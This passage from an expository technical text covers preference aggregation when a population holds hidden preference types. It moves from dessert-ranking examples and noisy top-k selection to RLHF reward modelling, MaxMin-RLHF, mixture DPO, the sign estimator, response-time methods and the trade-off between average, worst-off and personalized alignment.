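The organisers now ask 100 people only "pie or doughnut?", and 60 choose the pie. According to the model, the pie wins with 180 Borda points. But suppose half of those 60 people belong to a new type, which ranks the desserts cheesecake, brownie, pie, doughnut.

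| Dessert | Points predicted by the model | True points |
|---|---|---|
| Pie | 180 | 120 |
| Brownie | 160 | 160 |
| Cheesecake | 140 | 200 |
| Doughnut | 120 | 120 |

The pie ties for last, 0.8 points per person behind the cheesecake. Asking more people the same question would not reveal the mistake, because the model fits every answer perfectly. Minimax regret, which doesn't rely on the model, would at least show that the evidence is weak. Given these answers, the pie could be as much as 2.4 points per person behind another dessert.

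The organisers can guard against a wrong model by using part of the second round to ask questions whose answers it already predicts. In this example, the model predicts that everyone who chose the pie over the doughnut also prefers the pie to the cheesecake. If the organisers put that question to ten of the 60, the chance that none of them contradicts the model is about one in 2,500. In a Mallows mixture with φ above zero, some contradictions are normal, so the organisers would have to compare the number of contradictions with the number the model predicts.

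### Information per dollar

Zhao and colleagues tested a related way of letting a model choose questions. Their program repeatedly picks the person and question with the highest value of

(expected gain in information) / (cost of the answer).

Of the several measures of information tried, the proposed one takes the pair of items whose order is least certain and divides their estimated utility gap by its standard error. After each answer, the program updates the model and chooses the next question, until the money runs out.

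In one simulation, a program questioned 20 people to predict the decision of a group of five others. There were ten items, and a question could ask for a comparison, a favourite from all ten or a full ranking. The costs were based on workers' answer times, but the preferences were simulated. The program started with 50 random comparisons and had $0.90 to spend. It matched the accuracy of random questions with 20% less money when only first places counted and 23.5% less under Borda scoring.

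The program rarely asked for just a favourite, and with one of the measures it almost always asked for full rankings. This fits the answer times, since someone who has read ten descriptions can rank all ten with little extra effort. A program that looks only one question ahead can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Zhao and colleagues note that it can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans further ahead.

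The test provides little evidence about hidden types, because Zhao and colleagues use a single Plackett-Luce model in which a person's utilities depend on known attributes of the person and the items. People can differ only in ways that their recorded attributes explain. The simulated answers also came from the same model that the program used, so the test couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

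### Finding the best items in one true order

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in which there is one true order of m items and each comparison may be wrong. The aim is to find the top k items with as few comparisons as possible in a limited number of rounds. This k is not the number of choices each person lists.

A second round can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. To decide whether an item belongs in the top k, a method has to compare it with something between it and the cut-off. In a single round, nobody knows which items are near the cut-off, so a method that must get every item right has to compare nearly all pairs, or about 500,000 for 1,000 items. With two rounds and no errors, the organisers can first compare ten random items with all the others, using about 10,000 comparisons. This places most items clearly above or below the cut-off. Perhaps 200 remain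 in doubt, and comparing all of them with each other takes another 20,000, for a total of about 30,000.

Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, proved that when each answer is correct with probability 2/3, the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to m² for one round and m^(4/3) for two. If the top k items must also be in the right order, both numbers grow by a factor of log k, and the two-round method needs additional comparisons when k is large.

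Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, let an answer be correct with probability (1 + γ)/2. If a single round uses d × m comparisons, the best methods put on the order of m / (dγ²) items on the wrong side of the cut-off. Four rounds are enough to place every item correctly, with high probability, using on the order of

m log m / γ²

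comparisons. For a cut-off in the middle of the order, no method can improve on that rate, however many rounds it uses.

These results assume that every comparison is equally reliable. In *PAC Top-k Identification under SST in Limited Rounds*, Agarwal, Khanna and Patil assume only strong stochastic transitivity, the condition described earlier for testing a single scale. Finding approximately the top k of m items then takes on the order of mk comparisons, even with unlimited rounds. Three rounds require nearly the same number, and two require about m^(4/3) + mk, ignoring logarithmic factors.

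### Why mixed populations are different

All three results require a single order that most answers support. In the earlier population with three strict rankings, two-thirds majorities form a cycle, so there is no true order to find, even though every answer looks as reliable as in the model where 2/3 of answers are correct.

Even if the majorities agree on an order, its top item may not be the one the group wants. Suppose 51% of people rank the desserts pie, brownie, cheesecake, and 49% rank them brownie, cheesecake, pie. A majority prefers the pie to each of the others, so a method for noisy comparisons would look for the pie. But the brownie earns 1.49 Borda points per person and the pie only 1.02. Finding the pie would also take many comparisons, because its majorities correspond to γ = 0.02, which makes the factor 1/γ² equal to 2,500.

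The theorems also assume that repeated comparisons are independent. Someone who firmly prefers the brownie will give the same answer every time, so the organisers would have to ask a different person each time. The methods ignore who gave which answer, which is the information that reveals types.

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) study a version of the problem that does fit mixed populations. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* covers how to find the k most biased coins in a set when the number of rounds is limited. Each item can be treated as a coin, with a toss meaning that a randomly chosen person compares it with a random rival. As described earlier, these comparisons measure the item's average Borda score. In the 51/49 example, the brownie wins 74.5% of them and the pie 51%. With 50 tosses for each, the brownie comes out ahead about 99% of the time. Organisers with many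 items could drop the clear losers after one round and use the next round to test those that remain.

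## What do preference types change in the training of language models?

Developers train chatbots partly on pairwise comparisons. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the chatbot to write more answers like the chosen one. The items are texts instead of desserts, and most appear in only one or two comparisons. The usual method still fits one Bradley-Terry scale to everyone's choices.

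### One reward model for everyone

Nobody can estimate a separate score for every possible text. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, usually a language model that they have altered to output a number for each prompt and answer. This number is the utility, or the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry score. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of

−log [1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)))],

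which is maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model computes its output from features of the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

The next step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength c keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The ideal result is

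new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / c).

This step can turn a small error into a large one. In the 70/30 example, the single fit scores A 0.10 higher than B, although B has the higher mean. If the chatbot originally wrote answers A and B equally often, training with c = 0.1 would raise A's share to about 73%, and training with c = 0.02 would raise it to more than 99%.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must differ from the best one for type t by at least an amount proportional to

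ε × (1 − πₜ),

where πₜ is the type's mixing proportion and ε measures how far its choices differ from those of the other types. With two types, ε is the same for both, so the bound is four times as large for a 20% minority as for the 80% majority.

They also tested this with two groups of users, which GPT-4 simulated from descriptions of each group's tastes. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original, Tulu2-7B.

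| Training data or method | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single model, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single model, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model is wrong about the minority's preferences more than half the time. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy falls from 69% to 57%, but they weight both groups equally. Weighted by group size, accuracy would stay at 69%, so a developer who tested the reward model on the same mix of people would not notice the problem.

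### Assigning people to reward models

MaxMin-RLHF looks for the types first and then trains one chatbot for all of them:

1. Start with K reward models.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Train the chatbot. At each step, find the type with the lowest average reward and update the chatbot to raise it.

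Steps 2 to 4 are a simplified form of EM that assigns each person entirely to one type and ignores the mixing proportions. In the earlier dessert example, a diner who has said only "A over B" is type 1 with probability 46%, but this method would treat the diner as certainly type 1. The shortcut does little harm when people answer many questions.

In the Tulu2-7B tests, the algorithm had 60 training users, 30 from each group, and sorted all of them correctly within four rounds. The fairest comparison for the resulting chatbot is therefore the single reward model trained on equal groups. Chakraborty and colleagues made this comparison for three pairs of groups, and MaxMin-RLHF had the higher win rate for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any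 single difference.

In a smaller test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These two wishes are compatible, but when one group wants long reviews and the other wants short ones, the worst-off rule can only produce a compromise.

Step 5 also has a weakness that comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for one type would fit its choices equally well. But adding that constant could change which type looks worst off, and so which type the chatbot learns to please. Developers can avoid this by measuring each type's gain over the original chatbot, because the constant then cancels.

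### EM without reward models

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as

c × log (new probability of the answer / old probability),

and puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then fit the chatbot directly to the comparisons.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) extends DPO to hidden preference types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such methods as using EM to infer the types and train a chatbot for each one. Each chatbot also serves as the reward model for its type. EM alternates between computing how probable each type is, given the observed choices, and retraining every chatbot with the comparisons weighted by these probabilities. MaxMin-RLHF produces one compromise chatbot, while this method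 produces K specialized ones and does not determine which one each user should get.

Chidambaram and colleagues also argue that pairwise comparisons are sometimes not enough to distinguish the types, and that people should compare three answers at a time. This is the earlier problem of identifying types from pairs, applied to language models.

MoPLEx (Li and colleagues, August 2026) uses rankings of m answers instead of pairs and fits Plackett-Luce types by EM. It lengthens each ranking by having the original language model write more answers, which all go at the bottom. It calculates the rewards of a few answers exactly and estimates the others from how those rewards change with the text's numerical representation, which cuts running time by about half and memory use by about two thirds.

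Li and colleagues compared MoPLEx with MaxMin-RLHF, EM-based DPO and MiCRo, a 2025 mixture of Bradley-Terry models. In the first data set, the "types" were four criteria for grading answers, such as honesty and helpfulness. In the second, they were twelve demographic profiles.

| | Four criteria | Twelve profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Correct type, three earlier mixtures | 27% | 18% to 20% |
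| Correct order of two answers, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Correct order of two answers, best other method | 63.3% | 57.7% |

Of the other methods, the one that ordered answers best in each column fitted a single scale, so the earlier mixture models added complexity on these data without improving predictions.

MoPLEx's gains don't show that it overcomes the limits on identifying types. Li and colleagues prove that their longer rankings identify the types, but the proof assumes that people could have placed the added answers anywhere. The algorithm always puts those answers last, regardless of who did the ranking, so two populations that give the same original rankings still produce the same data. Without the added answers, MoPLEx still orders 70.7% of pairs correctly in the first data set, so the added answers account for only part of its lead.

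The 57% accuracy for the twelve profiles is surprising because each example contains just one pairwise comparison. If the profiles are equally common and answer the same questions, even a perfect method can identify the right one at most 17% of the time. The higher accuracy suggests that the texts differed between profiles, which would make the task easier than inferring types from choices.

### Correcting the average with two answers per person

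A developer who wants to maximize average utility doesn't necessarily need to find the types. Anonymous choices are not enough in general, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that pairs of answers from the same person allow an approximate correction to the single fit. Like the repeated questions described earlier, these pairs show how much people differ, and the developer can base the correction on the variance of people's utility gaps.

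Suppose half of users prefer A by a gap of 1.0 and the other half prefer B by 0.4, so the mean gap is 0.30 in favor of A. The single fit gives 0.27. If each person answers the same question twice, independently, a simple version of the correction raises the estimate to 0.296. But the correction works only when people's gaps are fairly similar. In the 70/30 population, it moves the estimate from +0.10 to +0.15, further from the true mean of −0.2.

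### The sign estimator

In October 2025, Aouad and colleagues proposed the *sign estimator*, which needs no information about who made which choice. Ordinary training fits a utility function to the share of people who choose each answer. The sign estimator instead selects the utility function that agrees with the most individual choices, ignoring the size of the gaps in utility. When tastes are symmetric, majorities agree with mean utilities, as described earlier, so this function ranks the answers correctly.

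For example, suppose users care about detail and humour. Half give detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average user cares only about detail. If the differences between answers follow independent standard normal distributions, the ordinary fit gives humour 23% as much weight as detail, however many comparisons it uses. The second half have weaker preferences overall, so they have more influence on the fit. The sign estimator's weight for humour approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows.

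Aouad and colleagues prove that when each of n people makes one comparison, the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the angle therefore takes eight times as many people. More general methods can have rates like n^(−1/d) for d features, so with ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many people. Besides symmetry, the theorem requires that some questions are close calls and that some people have tastes near the average.

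The method recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their size, so developers have to set the penalty strength c separately. Finding the function that agrees with the most choices is NP-hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count of agreements with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen during training.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

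| | Single Bradley-Terry fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Angle, with 12 times the variance in tastes | 74.4° | 49.7° |
| Pairs in the wrong order, same variance | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The simulated people's tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its main assumption. But an angle of 41.6° is a large error, and the sign estimator fails in the 70/30 population, whose tastes are far from symmetric.

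Aouad and colleagues also ran the clustering algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF on these data and used it to estimate the average. With two types, it did better than the single fit, but it got worse with three and five. The sign estimator beat all three versions, even though only the clustering algorithm had information about which answers came from the same person. The test was hard for clustering because each user made only five comparisons and the population consisted of 200 different people rather than a few types.

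### How long people take to answer

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from anonymous choices without assuming symmetric tastes.

They rely on the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. While a person thinks, the evidence moves up or down at random, with an average speed v equal to the difference between the person's utilities for A and B. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary b and B when it reaches −b. If we ignore how long the choice takes, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

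With b = 1, the people in the 70/30 population who strongly prefer B take about a third less time to decide, on average, than those who mildly prefer A. As a result, people who choose B answer about 20% faster than people who choose A, which shows that many of B's supporters feel more strongly than A's supporters.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for every response time. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiply each choice by the weight for its response time, and take the average. For b = 1, the weights are roughly as follows.

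| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

They prove that the expected value of this average equals the mean of v for any distribution of tastes, and that no other smooth weighting has this property. The boundary b is unknown in practice, but they estimate it from the fastest answers. They then prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true average as the number of people grows, even if each person answers only once. The result extends to many different questions if utility is a weighted sum of known features.

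The theorem gives no rate for the whole method, and the boundary estimate improves slowly. Its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and Echenique and colleagues let λ grow as (log n)^(3/2), so going from a thousand people to a million cuts the bias by less than a factor of three.

In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry fit stopped falling as the data grew, while that of the response-time method kept falling. Echenique and colleagues then used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They compared each method's weights for money and delay with the average of weights fitted to each participant separately. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method's weights were about 4° from the direction of that average (a cosine similarity of about 0.998) and the Bradley-Terry fit's were about 6.5° from it (0.993 to 0.994), so both methods were close. They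 did not compare the response-time method with EM or test it on chatbot answers.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning the same degree of caution, so someone who clicks quickly out of boredom would appear to have strong preferences. Response times also include time spent reading, which is a problem especially when two chatbot answers fill a page each. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but developers would first have to record response times, which standard data sets for training language models don't include.

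### Several orderings within one language model

Researchers can also fit mixtures to choices made by a language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, from September 2026, covers seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model to choose between every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. "Preferences" here refers only to patterns in these choices, not to what happens inside the model.

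The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than a single ordering with random errors could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. They then fitted up to five Bradley-Terry types, each with its own probability of answering at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single scale did.

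The table shows the effective number of types, which is lower than the actual number when some types are much rarer than others.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |

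Human answers to the moral dilemmas had an effective number of 2.57 preference types. The largest type, with 59% of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while a second, with 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled that of the largest human type, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Training a chatbot on one reward model for everyone could produce such an ordering, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

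Types can differ because of a factual error rather than a difference in values. In one DeepSeek-R1 type, Denver is the third-largest of the 50 cities, and in another it is 41st. The error appears in some answers and not in others.

The researchers' method failed to recover known types from simulated data when many types had highly correlated scores or when random answers dominated. Even in a five-type example that worked fairly well, the rarest types had the least accurate scores, and the method underestimated random answering. These errors matter for results like DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 types in the moral dilemmas, which is close to the limit of five and in the range where recovery was weakest. Four of the 29 fits also failed the researchers' convergence checks, though none of the four were for DeepSeek-R1 in the moral dilemmas.

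Each comparison was a separate query, so the data resemble anonymous answers from a crowd. Asking several questions in one conversation could show whether the same ordering holds from one answer to the next.

### Average, protect or separate?

Developers who know the types still have to decide how the chatbot should handle them. Suppose 80% of users like detailed answers and 20% like brief ones. The table shows how much each group gains or loses compared with the original chatbot, assuming the two groups' utilities are comparable.

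| Answers | Detail lovers | Brevity lovers | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long for everyone | +3 | −2 | +2.0 | −2 |
| Medium for everyone | +1.5 | +1 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Short for everyone | −1 | +3 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Each group's favourite | +3 | +3 | +3.0 | +3 |

Maximizing the average gives everyone long answers. It counts every user equally and considers how strongly they feel, but it can leave the same minority worse off on every question. Ordinary training gives firm preferences too little weight. *MixDPO* tries to correct this by modelling preference strength as a continuous distribution, without dividing people into types.

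Protecting the worst-off group leads to medium answers. The case for this is strongest when everyone has to use the same chatbot and a bad result for a minority would be serious. But the rule gives a group of 1% as much weight as a group of 40%, so a type of careless annotators could control the training. Rare types are also the hardest to estimate. If a fit splits one type into two identical halves, neither the average nor the worst-off score changes, but one spurious type with extreme tastes can change the worst-off score completely. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and computationally demanding, and proposes training chatbots separately and then combining them.

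Giving each group its favourite is best for everyone in this example, provided the developer knows who belongs to which group. If the chatbot mistakes a fraction e of each group for the other, the average gain falls to 3 − 4.2e. Once e exceeds 24%, giving everyone long answers produces a higher average gain.

The number of answers needed to identify a new user's type depends on how different the types are. If one type chooses A 73% of the time and the other 27%, and both are equally common, it takes about six answers on average to be 95% sure of the user's type.

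Researchers have proposed several ways to serve users separately:

- *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) clusters users by EM and trains one robot controller for each cluster.
- *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each reward with past rewards from the same cluster, so that the majority's rewards don't set the standard for everyone.
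- *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses a person's choices to estimate a continuous hidden variable instead of a type.
- *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's rewards from a few example comparisons.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines the case where users judge answers by the same features but weight them differently. It works out how varied the users must be for a system to learn each user's best answer while always giving its current best guess.

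The three aims need different data.

| Aim | From annotators | From each new user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average | Anonymous choices if tastes are symmetric; otherwise response times or several answers per person | Nothing |
| Protect the worst-off type | Several answers per person, and rewards that are comparable between types | Nothing |
| Serve each type separately | Several answers per person | A few comparisons or a stated preference |

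A developer can link several of a person's choices with a random code instead of a name, but the record can still reveal personal views, especially on moral or political questions. For a preference such as length, the developer doesn't need this record if it offers users a setting for long or short answers. Giving each preference type different answers is harder to justify when people have to share the result, as with a summary for a whole committee, or when one user's preferred answer could harm someone else.
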